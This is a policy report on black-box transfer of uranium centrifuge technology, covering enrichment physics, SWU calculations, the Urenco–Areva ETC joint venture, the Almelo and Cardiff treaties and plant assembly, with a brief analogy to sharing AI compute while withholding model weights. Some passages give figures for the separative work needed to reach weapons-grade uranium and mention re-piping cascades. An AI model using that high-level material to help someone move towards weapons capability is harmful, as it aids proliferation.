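# Black-Box Transfer of Enrichment Technology and Its Lessons for Shared AI Compute

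## What enrichment know-how is and how it can be withheld

Black-box transfer is the supply of working equipment to a partner who may use it but may not learn how it is designed or made. The best-known case is uranium enrichment, the industrial process that makes fuel for most nuclear reactors and can also make the explosive material for nuclear weapons. Only a few companies and states have enrichment know-how, which is the designs, manufacturing methods and practical skill needed to reproduce the machines. Many more want the fuel, and some want a plant on their own soil. Under a black-box arrangement, the technology holder (the company or state that has the know-how and decides who else may learn it) supplies the plant without sharing the know-how. Governments and companies considering sharing the computers used for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice.

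### Centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which are isotopes, or atoms of the same element that differ in weight. Of these, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20% uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more.

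Enrichment plants separate the uranium isotopes by weight because the two are almost identical chemically. A conversion plant first turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature. A molecule of this gas with uranium-235 is about 1% lighter than one with uranium-238.

The gas centrifuge exploits that 1% difference. *Gas Centrifuge* (2008), a self-study training course from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses centrifuge plants, describes how the machine works. Operators feed the gas into a thin-walled cylinder, the rotor, which spins at high speed inside an evacuated casing. The spin presses the gas into a thin layer against the wall, with the heavier molecules slightly more concentrated at the wall and the lighter ones towards the axis. A slow circulation along the length of the rotor increases this small difference, so that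 gas richer in uranium-235 gathers at one end and depleted gas at the other. Stationary scoops draw off the two streams.

One pass through a centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. The NRC course gives an enrichment factor per stage of more than 1.05, and a factor of exactly 1.05 would raise natural uranium from 0.71% to about 0.75% uranium-235. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade, where each stage sends its enriched gas forward to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one. Each machine also handles very little gas, so a stage needs many in parallel. The European Commission's *Areva/Urenco/ETC JV* (2004), a merger decision on the centrifuge maker ETC, gives a centrifuge cascade perhaps 10 to 20 stages. Gaseous diffusion, the older method of forcing the gas through porous membranes, needed about 1,400.

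A full plant holds tens of thousands of centrifuges in many parallel cascades, and the operator can start the first cascades before the rest are built, which helps commercially but makes arms control harder. In *Navigating a New Era for Nuclear Energy in the Middle East*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Albalawi (2026) points out that centrifuge plants are easier to hide because they take up little space, and that a state can expand one fairly quickly once it has the designs and know-how.

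### How a customer calculates enrichment

Three streams of uranium pass through any enrichment plant. The feed goes in; the enriched product and the depleted remainder, called tails, come out. Write F, P and T for their masses and x for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, two balances hold, which World Nuclear University (2025) sets out in its teaching slides:

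F = P + T

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

Together they fix how much feed a given product needs:

F/P = (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T)

The effort of separation has its own measure, the separative work unit (SWU), which the industry uses to state a plant's capacity and to price its service. The formula is:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives V in an equivalent form and calls it the value function. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as a sample approaches purity in either one. The SWU figure is the value of the two streams leaving the plant minus the value of the stream entering it, which measures how much the plant has separated the isotopes. If the masses are in kilograms, the result is also in kilograms, even though it measures effort rather than an amount of material.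 The SWU is not a unit of energy either.

The European Commission gives an example that is easy to check. A customer wants 1 kg of uranium at 3%, from a plant that leaves 0.25% uranium-235 in the tails. Natural uranium contains 0.711% by weight. The feed is then (0.03 − 0.0025) / (0.00711 − 0.0025), or 5.965 kg, which leaves 4.965 kg of tails. The value function comes to 3.268 for the product, 5.959 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. So:

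SWU = (1 × 3.268) + (4.965 × 5.959) − (5.965 × 4.869) ≈ 3.8

According to the Commission, the customer needs about 6.0 kg of natural uranium and 3.8 SWU. If the plant strips the tails further, to 0.15%, the same kilogram takes 5.1 kg of natural uranium but 5.0 SWU. Buyers choose based on whether uranium or enrichment is more expensive at the time.

Real contracts follow this arithmetic. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an electricity company supplies the natural uranium and buys SWU at an agreed tails level. At the spot price of $92 per SWU that the association reports for March 2022, the enrichment in the Commission's example would have cost about $350. The enricher may run the plant at a lower tails level than the contract names, use less uranium than the customer delivered, and sell the surplus for its own profit. Electricity companies have recently tried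 to negotiate a share of that benefit. A buyer still does not need to know how the plant runs from day to day to get exactly the fuel it paid for.

A partner also does not need to know anything about the centrifuge, because no term in these equations refers to rotor speed, materials, bearings or pipe layout. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a 2026 explainer, that the feed and the separative work depend only on the concentrations, whatever the technology. In *Separation Theory*, Barzashka and Oelrich even treat the individual machine as a black box and track only what flows in and out. A partner can therefore plan a reactor programme, compare prices and check deliveries by weight and concentration without knowing how the centrifuge works, and black-box supply would be hard to sell if this were not so.

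### Why one plant serves reactors and bombs

The same equations show why suppliers guard the machines so closely. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium comes early. With feed at 0.7% and tails at 0.3%, Holdren finds that 1 kg of reactor uranium at 5% requires 7.29 SWU, while 1 kg at 93%, a level often cited as ideal for weapons, requires 202 SWU. But someone who already has 5% uranium needs only 19.7 kg of it and 58 more SWU to make the same kilogram at 93%, because 71% of the total work went into making the reactor fuel. Enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238. Making that kilogram from natural uranium requires processing 232 kg, most of which has already gone out with the tails by the time the uranium reaches 5%.

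Holdren estimates that one large reactor needs 146,000 SWU a year, which takes about 2,900 modern Western centrifuges, and calculates that the same capacity could enrich uranium for roughly 15 to 30 weapons a year. A plant of that size is small by commercial standards. Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, had a capacity of 17.9 million SWU a year in 2022.

Opinions differ on how easily a civil plant could make the change. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, writes that weapons uranium would have to come from plants specially designed for it. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, holds that operators can convert a centrifuge plant to military use rather quickly, and Albalawi describes how they might re-pipe the cascades or pass the uranium through them repeatedly. The association is right about commercial plants as built, most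 of which are set up to enrich uranium to no more than about 5%. But that limit depends on piping and settings, which people on the site can alter, so Glaser's view is the safer one to plan on.

### Output, operation, design and manufacture

"Enrichment technology" is too coarse a term for deciding what to share, since a partner could receive any of four different things.

Output is the enriched uranium. Operating knowledge covers how to start the machines, feed the cascades, read the instruments and shut off a centrifuge that fails. Design information includes the drawings and specifications of components such as the rotors, bearings and magnets. Manufacturing skill is the ability to turn those drawings into tens of thousands of machines that survive years of spinning.

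The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states that agrees on common rules for nuclear trade, makes similar distinctions in its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). The definitions separate the "use" of an item, which includes installation, maintenance and repair, from its "development" and its "production". They also separate technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, from technical assistance, which may include training or working knowledge. The last distinction matters in practice because a supplier can lock up a blueprint, but people take their working knowledge with them when they change employers.

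Of the four, manufacturing skill is probably the hardest to acquire. The idea of separating isotopes by centrifugal force dates from 1919, and researchers at the University of Virginia made it work on chlorine in 1934. But according to the NRC course, centrifuges were not proven viable for uranium until the 1960s, after long trouble with engineering and materials. A rotor has to pass through speeds at which it naturally vibrates, so its drive and bearings must tolerate the shaking. Makers moved from aluminium to special steels and then to composites, and each new series of machines took about eight years from research to installation.

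Commercial evidence also suggests that centrifuge know-how is hard to replace. When the French company Areva (now Orano) bought half of ETC from Urenco, the two firms told the European Commission that Areva would need 10 to 15 years to bring its own centrifuge to industrial feasibility. They wanted the deal approved and so had reason to make the alternative look slow, but the Commission itself thought it extremely unlikely that such a machine would match Urenco's, which had been in continuous development for more than thirty years. The American company USEC restarted centrifuge work in 1998 and expected to be fully operational in 2008. According to the World Nuclear Association, it was running about 20 prototypes in late 2007, and the project largely halted in 2009 for lack of finance. USEC's obstacles were financial as well as technical, but if a company in a rich country with decades of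 enrichment experience can struggle like this, manufacturing skill is valuable to withhold, even from a partner that has the finished machine in its own building.

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, suppliers of established enrichment technologies should avoid, "as far as practicable", transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology", and should seek the recipient's agreement to accept equipment on terms that do not permit replication. They should share the information needed for regulation and for safe installation and operation, but only as much as necessary and without revealing the enabling technology. This leaves much to judgement, because no rule fixes in advance how much a safety inspector has to see. Partners in a joint enrichment enterprise may also agree to share the enabling technology among themselves.

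### Three ways to supply enrichment

Albalawi's UNIDIR study, published in July 2026, sorts international cooperation on enrichment into three models: services only, black-box transfer and full transfer. They differ in how much of the technology reaches the recipient.

| What the recipient gets | Services only | Black-box transfer | Full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operating knowledge | No | Some | Yes |
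| Design information | No | Only what safety and licensing demand | Yes |
| Manufacturing skill | No | No | Yes, if the recipient can absorb it |

Under a services-only arrangement, the plant stays in the supplier's country and the partner receives fuel or a right to it. Partners may also own shares. Belgium, Iran, Italy and Spain joined France in the Eurodif venture of 1973, but France alone operated the plant, and the others were entitled to part of the product. The World Nuclear Association notes that Iran's entitlement was constrained, and this risk is the model's obvious weakness for customers. Russia's centre at Angarsk, founded in 2007, offers shareholders similar terms.

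Full transfer gives the recipient enough to run the technology independently or build it at home. Albalawi finds few civilian cases since the 1970s, when exporting states began to tighten their controls. The prominent one is West Germany's 1975 agreement with Brazil, which covered an experimental enrichment method called the jet nozzle. Brazil never brought the method fully into operation, and in the 1980s it turned to developing its own centrifuges outside international inspection. Access to the designs was evidently not enough to create an industry. But the method was unproven, so the case is weak evidence of what a state would do with the full designs of a working centrifuge.

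Black-box transfer lies between these. The recipient state hosts the plant, and in some cases its own people operate it, but they are not allowed to see the sensitive parts. Russia supplied centrifuges to China this way from the 1990s, and a plant in New Mexico uses ETC centrifuges on similar terms. In both cases the supplier made and installed the machines without the recipient's staff, and local operators did not see the internal components during assembly.

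Albalawi observes that all such recipients so far have been recognised nuclear-weapon states, and that there is no precedent in a non-nuclear-weapon state, one that has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Germany and the Netherlands are partial exceptions, since they are non-nuclear-weapon states that host Urenco plants, which Albalawi also describes as black boxes to their host governments. But both countries founded Urenco together with Britain and supervise its technology by treaty, so there is still no precedent for a newcomer that had no part in developing the machines.

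There is no agreed technical definition of a black box. The term first described supplying sensitive equipment in prefabricated form to protect trade secrets and patented designs. Governments later adopted the practice to curb the spread of nuclear weapons, with the aim of stopping the recipient from replicating the technology or misusing the plant it has.

Preventing replication and preventing misuse call for different measures. To prevent replication, a supplier can seal the casings, keep local staff away during installation and withhold the manufacturing methods, so that even someone who opens a machine cannot readily make another. To prevent misuse, the supplier can set terms that forbid changes to the pipes, restrict access to the control software and require devices that reveal tampering. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also treats the two aims separately. Besides its clause on replication,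 it asks suppliers to seek a binding promise that the plant will never produce uranium enriched above 20%, and to design the plant to prevent this as far as they can. Achieving one aim does not guarantee the other. A host could use the supplied rotors to enrich uranium for a bomb without ever learning how to make them, or copy the machine in a workshop elsewhere while keeping every promise about enrichment levels.

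Judgements of black-box transfer tend to differ depending on which aim the author considers. In 2009, Glaser examined a German proposal for a multinational plant on international territory, with centrifuges supplied by an existing technology holder. He concluded that the black box is a viable way to use the technology without spreading sensitive information, but doubted that the technology holders would support such a project. Albalawi considers misuse as well as copying, and calls the approach's effectiveness in preventing proliferation unclear. Both can be right, since Glaser's conclusion covers only the spread of information.

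### The same question for AI

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model's outputs fit the developer's data and goals. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer a request, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Training methods are the data, code, recipes and practical skill used to produce a model, and they are the nearest equivalent of a centrifuge maker's know-how. A partner could host a cluster of chips, own a share of it or use its output, as partners in enrichment plants do. The question is whether the technology holder can allow this while withholding the weights and training methods from the partner. Unlike a centrifuge factory, the weights have to be present on the shared machines whenever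 the model runs there.

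## How the Enrichment Technology Company separates ownership from access

Urenco and the French company Orano compete to sell enrichment. Each owns half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) and buys its centrifuges from it. Their shares give them votes and profits, but no right to learn how ETC designs and makes its machines. Two sets of rules, dating from 2003 to 2006, govern what each owner can learn. Commitments under European competition law limit what the rivals can find out about each other's business through ETC, and a treaty between Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands protects information about the centrifuge.

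### Why Areva and Urenco made the deal

Orano, then trading as Areva, belonged almost entirely to the French state and had a single enrichment plant, the Eurodif diffusion plant at Tricastin. Pintat (2005), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate, said the plant had run since 1979 with an expected life of 25 years and that maintenance could hardly keep it going beyond 2015. Electricity made up about 60% of its enrichment cost, and three of the four reactors at the neighbouring power station ran only to supply it. By the European Commission's figures, gaseous diffusion used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, compared with about 50 for a modern centrifuge plant.

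Another diffusion plant would have cost Areva too much in electricity to be competitive. The French atomic energy commission (CEA), Areva's controlling shareholder, had spent heavily on laser enrichment, but in July 2000 a panel of independent experts concluded that the method would not be competitive in time to replace the old plant. The remaining option was centrifuges, which the CEA had stopped researching in 1978.

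The companies estimated that a French centrifuge would take 10 to 15 years to reach industrial feasibility. A programme restarted in 2004 would therefore have reached that point between 2014 and 2019, after the old diffusion plant's planned closure in 2012. For a company that had never worked on centrifuges, they estimated about 20 years, which implies that France's abandoned research would have saved five to ten years. The Commission noted, however, that Areva had at various times said publicly that the diffusion plant could run into the early 2020s. That would have left time for a French centrifuge, but Areva would have had to pay rising electricity prices while it waited. Areva also talked to the Japanese enricher JNFL before it chose Urenco. It called the joint venture with Urenco "by far the most economic, the least risky and the quickest solution".

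Urenco wanted a return on its past investment. Selling half of ETC brought in money immediately, and gaining Areva as a customer enlarged the market for ETC's machines. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, a report to the French National Assembly, Remiller (2005) adds that Urenco hoped to strengthen its position in export markets. The companies did not disclose the price, but Pintat found a down payment of €150 million in Areva's accounts for 2003. Areva also agreed to pay ETC a royalty based on the capacity of the centrifuges it received, so Urenco, as half-owner of ETC, would earn something from its competitor's growth.

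To make the sale possible, Urenco moved its centrifuge factories, intellectual property and specialist staff into ETC, along with the money to run them. ETC would research, design and manufacture centrifuges, while Urenco and Areva would each run enrichment plants and compete for customers. Urenco thus became a buyer of centrifuges that its own engineers had developed, and the restrictions on ETC's owners apply to Urenco as well as to Areva.

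Areva and Urenco signed their agreement on 24 November 2003. It could take effect only after the European Commission accepted its impact on competition and the four governments concluded a treaty, as Areva's chief executive later explained in *La nouvelle usine d'enrichissement d'uranium d'AREVA* (Oursel, 2011).

### The commercial wall

Areva and Urenco together held more than 80% of the enrichment market in the European Community, and the European Commission feared that sharing a machine supplier would lead them to stop competing. Under the first draft of the deal, the board's voting rules and the information its members received would both have made it easier for the two companies to stop competing.

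Each owner appoints the same number of directors to ETC's board. Under the original terms, the budget, the business plan and any contract with an owner needed the consent of both owners' directors. Either owner could therefore have refused machines to the other and limited its sales. An enricher can sell more only by installing more centrifuges, because operators already run them at full capacity throughout their life. They do this because stopping and restarting centrifuges can damage them, and because most of the cost lies in building the plant.

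Directors would also have known how many centrifuges the rival had ordered, since they supervised the whole company. The companies had drafted guidelines under which directors would keep such information from the owner that appointed them, but the Commission thought these almost impossible to follow. Directors still drew their salaries from the owner they represented, not from ETC, and could sit on both companies' boards. The Commission found it "inconceivable that they can simply erase the information" when they returned to their commercial work. They also had little to fear from breaching the guidelines, because only ETC could sue them and its board would have had to approve the lawsuit unanimously.

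In September 2004 the companies offered a revised set of commitments, and the Commission cleared the deal on 6 October. A letter agreement removed the veto over expansion. When an owner wants more cascades than the budget provides for, ETC's executives now decide, and they may consider only ETC's commercial interest. They may have no contract or employment rights with either owner. But if ETC would have to invest more than a fixed sum in new equipment to fill the order, the decision goes back to the board and the veto returns. The public version of the Commission's decision gives this sum only as less than €20 million. The Commission expected it to cover any expansion likely in practice, but could not check the underlying figures in depth because they were classified to protect the centrifuge technology.

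The commitments on information were more detailed. ETC's directors may not be responsible for enrichment sales or marketing at the company that appointed them. They may receive commercially sensitive information only when their board duties require it, and they must return or destroy it when they leave. They may not negotiate ETC's contracts or tell their appointing company about individual agreements. ETC keeps its factories separate from its owners' plants and may dismiss senior staff at once for breaching confidentiality. ETC's auditors check compliance every year, and the owners send the auditors' report to the Commission.

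These rules are stronger than the original guidelines because they do not depend only on directors keeping secrets. Directors have less use for a rival's order book if they have no sales job, and less reason to study it if they cannot block an order. Auditors must check the executives' independence, the directors' other jobs and the wording of contracts, but they are not required to check the clause that forbids directors to request or receive information they do not need. That clause would be hard to audit anyway.

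The commercial restrictions in the commitments do little to protect the centrifuge design. They define "commercially sensitive information" as business data such as prices, customers, costs and capacity. The ban on outside jobs exempts "purely technical responsibilities in enrichment plant management", so an engineer who runs cascades for Areva could sit on ETC's board. Another clause allows ETC and its owners to share even commercially sensitive information where project management or technical support requires it. The Commission wanted Areva to have the better technology so that it would stay in business as a competitor, and protecting the know-how was a matter for governments.

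### The Almelo treaty of 1970

The governments' rules began with Urenco. In the late 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each working on centrifuges and decided to work together. According to Remiller, France stayed out because it was ahead in gaseous diffusion, then the more mature technology. The three governments signed their treaty at Almelo in the Netherlands on 4 March 1970, and it entered into force on 19 July 1971. The text is in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971).

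Under the Almelo treaty, the three states promote joint companies that build and run centrifuge plants. Each state or its nominee may take an equal share in these companies. No state may exploit the centrifuge commercially outside this collaboration. A state that wants to start new centrifuge research for commercial purposes must first offer the programme to the joint companies, which have four months to accept it. The states also promise that the joint companies will not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

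A Joint Committee supervises the collaboration. Each state has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides on any proposal to send the collaboration's information or equipment outside the three countries or license its use there. Any one of the three states can therefore stop the technology from spreading further. Under Article IX, they can admit other countries or international organisations by jointly concluding agreements with them.

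The Almelo treaty forbade any transfer of the technology without a special agreement, according to the French government's explanatory statement to parliament (Douste-Blazy, 2005, *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord*). France could have joined the treaty, but according to Remiller this would have required a major revision, because some clauses did not fit the cooperation between Urenco and Areva. The governments instead negotiated a separate treaty under Article IX and copied much of the Almelo text. The founders thus kept their own committee, in which France has no vote, and created a second one to supervise ETC.

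### The Cardiff Agreement

The four governments signed the new treaty in Cardiff on 12 July 2005, but published sources conflict on when it took effect. The UK Government's web page *Agreement between the UK, the Netherlands, Germany and France regarding centrifuge technology* gives 1 July 2005, which cannot be right because it is eleven days before the signing. An edition printed in October 2005 states that the treaty is not in force. That edition was still in circulation in April 2007, when an Areva manager sent it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Smith (2007) forwarded it to colleagues at the Commission in the email *Cardiff Agreement* and remarked on the wording of the cover.

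The correct date for the treaty's entry into force is 1 July 2006, which appears in the official treaty series and in the UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). It also fits the timing of the sale. 1 July was a Saturday, and the two companies completed the sale that Monday, as AREVA (2006) announced in a press release. Their agreement was due to lapse unless the treaty entered into force by 31 December 2005. The treaty missed that deadline by six months, but the companies evidently still wanted the deal.

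The Cardiff Agreement concentrates centrifuge development in ETC. The governments may not carry out or support centrifuge research for commercial purposes outside ETC unless ETC has declined the project, and they must hold Urenco and Areva to the same rule. Even then, neither the companies nor the government concerned may use the results without first offering them to ETC on fair terms and waiting four months for an answer. This right of first refusal covers only commercial work, but it still makes stolen or remembered know-how less useful to ETC's owners. If Areva's engineers learned to make the rotor, Areva could not lawfully develop a rival machine for the market without first offering the project to ETC, which is half-owned by Urenco.

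ETC owns all patents, designs and other industrial rights from its research. The governments must also help ETC obtain any centrifuge technology that arises in a plant using its machines. If an operator in France discovers a better way to run a cascade, the improvement can go to ETC and then to Urenco's plants.

**Supply.** Article II(6) protects the right of Urenco and Areva to receive centrifuges from ETC "in such quantities as they certify is necessary" for their enrichment operations. The governments must also ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries. These clauses matter most when an owner wants to expand or replace a plant, because the centrifuges are designed to run without maintenance, according to the European Commission. The clauses and the 2004 letter agreement give Areva some protection against the main danger of buying a machine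 it cannot make, which is that the supplier may refuse to sell it more.

Each of the four governments has one representative on the Quadripartite Committee, which decides unanimously and can issue directives that ETC must carry out. The committee must approve changes in the control of ETC and the location of its factories. It also decides whether ETC's technology may leave the four countries, by transfer or under licence. France thus gained a veto over further transfers of the centrifuge technology, even though Areva had no right to know how ETC made the centrifuges. The veto is limited in one case, because the governments may not use the treaty to obstruct their earlier agreement with the United States on a plant there.

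Article VII(2) requires each government to ensure that holding shares in ETC, directly or indirectly, does not give a shareholder access to classified information. Classified information includes documents, drawings and information embodied in the equipment, so a centrifuge installed in France is itself secret.

An annex sets out who may see such information. Above the lowest grade of secrecy, a person needs a clearance from a national agency and a "need to know", which is a task that requires the information. A person who is not a citizen of one of the four countries also needs the committee's agreement. By 2011, according to Oursel, the holding company of the French plant's operator had six outside partners, among them Kansai and Sojitz of Japan and KHNP of South Korea. They could buy a share of the plant, but they would have needed the consent of all four governments to send a Japanese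 or Korean engineer to study its classified parts.

Before anyone visits a restricted area, the visitor's national agency must send the host country's agency a written accreditation stating its scope and duration. The host agency must also receive notice of each visit, including the subjects on which the visitor may see classified material. The agencies register documents in the two highest grades of secrecy separately and count them every year. If classified information goes missing, the agency concerned must tell the other three governments, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent a recurrence.

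These written procedures are thorough, but each country enforces them on its own territory. In France the national agency was the office of the senior defence official at the ministry of economy, finance and industry. Only France may prosecute a leak that occurs in France. The French state also owned more than 93% of Areva, the company that would gain most from a leak. The committee can demand reports from any national agency, but its decisions must be unanimous, so France could apparently block a demand concerning its own agency. The other three governments relied on French good faith, as the Almelo partners had relied on one another's since 1970.

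On the day they signed the treaty, the four governments also signed a side letter with more specific promises. In it, France promised to apply the secrecy rules already in force among the three Almelo states until the new committee agreed its own. The treaty forbids operators in France to use ETC technology to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The side letter goes further and limits any plant in France using this technology to producing uranium with less than 20% uranium-235.

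The Cardiff Agreement runs for 30 years, until 2036, and then renews for ten years at a time unless a government gives notice. If a government withdraws, the secrecy rules stay in force until the parties agree on replacements. This is a sensible precaution, because a departing partner would still have the machines, and its cleared staff would still know what they had learned.

### Who can refuse centrifuges to an owner's government

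On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help restore a fuel cycle for military reactors. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which the country has not produced since 1962. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) examines whether Britain's partners could stop ETC from supplying the centrifuges.

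The paper finds that neither treaty explicitly lets the committees deny centrifuges to a member country or attach conditions, although they decide on exports beyond the member countries. The ban on exploiting the centrifuge outside the partnership covers only commercial activity, which excludes enriching uranium for submarines. But Britain could not demand centrifuges for a military plant, because Article II(6) would not cover one.

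According to the panel, the partners can block the order by instructing their representatives in ETC to vote against it. The 2004 letter agreement removed vetoes only for orders from Urenco, Areva or a company that one of them controls. The panel expects Britain to build a dedicated plant outside Urenco's corporate structure, so the agreement would not cover an order for that plant. The agreement also preserves the owners' right to vote as the two government committees wish. The panel's reading therefore seems right, although Germany's position looks weaker than the others' because two private utilities, RWE and E.ON, hold the German share of Urenco.

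The panel expects the partners to agree. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate and that Britain had reserved the option of military use when the partners founded the company. France is unlikely to object, because its own plant with ETC centrifuges supplies low-enriched uranium for naval reactors. A decision through ETC's board would count as internal company business, so the public might learn little about it. The limits on use also differ between partners. France accepted a cap of 20% when it gained access to the centrifuge, while Britain, as a founder and a nuclear-weapon state, accepted no such cap.

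### A right to use and a right to know

The official documents appear to contradict one another on how much of the technology Areva received. Pintat told the Senate that Areva would have access to the technology without becoming its holder, under a licence and not a technology transfer ("non pas d'un transfert de technologie"). But the side letter lists a "Technology Transfer Agreement" among the contracts between the companies, and the European Commission wrote that the joint venture would lead to "a transfer of the centrifuge technology to Areva".

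Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "transfer". The Commission was interested in cost. It expected centrifuges to make Areva a stronger competitor by letting it enrich uranium more cheaply, and for that Areva only had to run them. Pintat was concerned with ownership, and ETC remained the sole owner of the technology. In 2011, Oursel likewise described ETC as the lessor of the process, and dated Areva's right to use it in the new French plant from 3 July 2006.

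According to Pintat, the licence committed ETC to give Areva all the information, processes, practical knowledge and intellectual property needed to design, build and operate the new plant. That is much more than a sealed machine and a manual. But while the Cardiff Agreement's definition of centrifuge technology covers both enrichment plants and the factories that make centrifuges, the licence Pintat describes covers only the enrichment plant. Areva would have needed to know such things as how to arrange the halls, connect the cascades and respond when a machine failed, but not how to make a rotor.

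A right to use allowed Areva to install ETC's machines in its plant, run them and sell the output, in return for a royalty. A right to know, meaning permission to see classified information, is separate, and Areva did not acquire it by buying shares. Article VII(2) excludes shareholders only from access "by reason of such shareholding", so the treaty does not rule out access on other grounds, such as a job that requires it. Pintat omits these words when summarizing the article and writes only that shareholders must not have access to classified information.

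The French authorities expected people to qualify in this way. Remiller lists managing the security clearances of French citizens working on the project among the French national agency's tasks. Some French staff would therefore see classified material, either at ETC or at the plant. As one of the supervisors, the French government could also receive information, but it may use it only for the collaboration. The table shows what each position brings.

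| Position | What it brings | What it does not bring |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of half of ETC | Profits, and votes on ETC's board | Access to classified information |
| Licensee running a plant | Centrifuges, and the information needed to design, build and run the plant | Ownership of the technology |
| Employee with a clearance | The classified information that the job requires | Permission to share it with colleagues who lack clearance or need |
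| Government on the Quadripartite Committee | A veto on exports of the technology, and reports of leaks | Freedom to use the information outside the collaboration |

Areva therefore has no access to the technology as a shareholder, but some of the people who work with the machines have partial access. This was probably unavoidable, because someone in France had to help design the plant, license it and keep it safe. Secrecy now depends on how narrowly the agencies define each person's need to know, and on whether people with clearance keep what they learn to themselves. Neither the treaty nor the commitments to the European Commission can show how well this has worked in practice.

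Later history offers only indirect evidence. In July 2026, twenty years after the sale, the International Panel on Fissile Materials still described ETC as owned equally by Urenco and Orano, and as the supplier of centrifuges for Urenco's plants and the French one. Orano has apparently not set up a centrifuge line of its own, which is what one would expect if the know-how had stayed inside ETC. But Orano also had little reason to build a rival machine, since it could buy a good one from a company it half owned and would have had to offer any commercial research project to ETC first.

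## How sealed centrifuges were supplied to plants in France and New Mexico

ETC makes centrifuges but does not run enrichment plants. Subsidiaries of Urenco and Orano hold the operating licences, run the cascades and sell the enrichment. The table compares the two plants that use ETC centrifuges outside Urenco's founding countries, and a third that Orano plans to build in Tennessee.

| | Georges Besse II, France | Eunice, New Mexico | Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
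|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | SET, a subsidiary of Orano | Louisiana Energy Services, a subsidiary of Urenco | Orano |
| Supplier of centrifuges | ETC | ETC | ETC |
| Yearly capacity | 7.5 million SWU | 4.3 million SWU | 7.4 million SWU planned |
| Cost | €4 billion | About $5 billion so far | $5 billion planned |
| Status | Commercial operation since April 2011 | Operating since June 2010 | Licensing decision due by 30 April 2027 |
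| Agreement that protects the centrifuge | Cardiff, 2005 | Washington, 1992 | Paris, 2011 |

### Why the industry called the French plant a black box

In 2005 the sale of half of ETC to Areva, as Orano was then called, was still waiting for political approval. Some people in the enrichment market thought Urenco was giving away its main advantage. In December the trade newsletter NuclearFuel reported that Urenco had since reassured them that Areva would own and operate its new plant but would not obtain design information about the centrifuges in it. These sources called the plant a "black box". Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire"'s *François Fillon visite l'usine Georges-Besse2 au Tricastin* (2009), a press release from a French anti-nuclear network, reprints the article.

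Paul Dawson, who headed planning and strategy at ETC, told the newsletter, "The interesting things in a centrifuge plant are what's inside the covers." Areva would not see them. ETC would protect its design while it made and assembled the machines, so Areva would not learn how to build them while setting up the plant. The plant that Urenco and its American partners wanted in New Mexico would follow the same basic model.

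Dawson had a motive to make the barrier sound solid, since Urenco's managers were under criticism for the deal. But his claim covered only the inside of the machine, so it is compatible with the licence that Pintat described to the French Senate, under which ETC would give Areva what it needed to design, build and operate the rest of the plant. Urenco's critics had thought that Areva was getting too much, but the French network mocked Areva for paying dearly to use a technology it could not see, when Iran had mastered centrifuges of its own.

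### From the factory to the cascade hall

ETC makes the centrifuge parts in its own factories in Germany and the Netherlands. The customer takes no part in manufacturing, and under the Cardiff rules anyone who sees classified work must have a clearance and a task that requires access. Manufacturing skill therefore stays with ETC's workforce. But the parts leave the factories, and the shape and materials of each one reveal some of the secret technology.

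ETC's staff assemble the machines at the customer's site. On 19 February 2008, Areva announced that ETC had taken possession of the assembly building at Tricastin, in France, where ETC's subsidiary ET France was to start work that summer (World Nuclear News, *Georges Besse II project reaches 'major milestone'*, 2008). Areva thus gave up control of one building inside its own project so that its supplier could work there in private. The plans for New Mexico also included a Centrifuge Assembly Building, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for the National Enrichment Facility* (2005).

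Assembly is probably the most exposed step. Until the covers go on, the rotors and bearings are visible, and the work takes place in the host country, near the customer's staff. ETC could have avoided this by shipping finished machines, but long rotors that must spin in near-perfect balance are probably hard to transport safely. ETC instead relied on controlling the building where the machines were assembled.

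The closed machines then go to the cascade halls, where workers fix them in place and connect them to the pipes. Albalawi's UNIDIR study found that in New Mexico the supplier installed the machines without the recipient's staff. The NRC evaluated a plan for three separation buildings there, each with two halls of eight cascades, or 48 cascades in total. Once a hall is running, the operator's employees work among the machines and can see the casings, pipes and instruments. American rules require the operator to prevent unauthorised people from even looking at classified enrichment equipment.

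Before the handover, Areva sent employees to learn how to run a centrifuge plant. Many of them trained at Capenhurst in England, where Urenco already operated centrifuges. Urenco was Areva's competitor, so the companies evidently thought they could share knowledge of how to operate centrifuges, though they did not share how to design or manufacture them.

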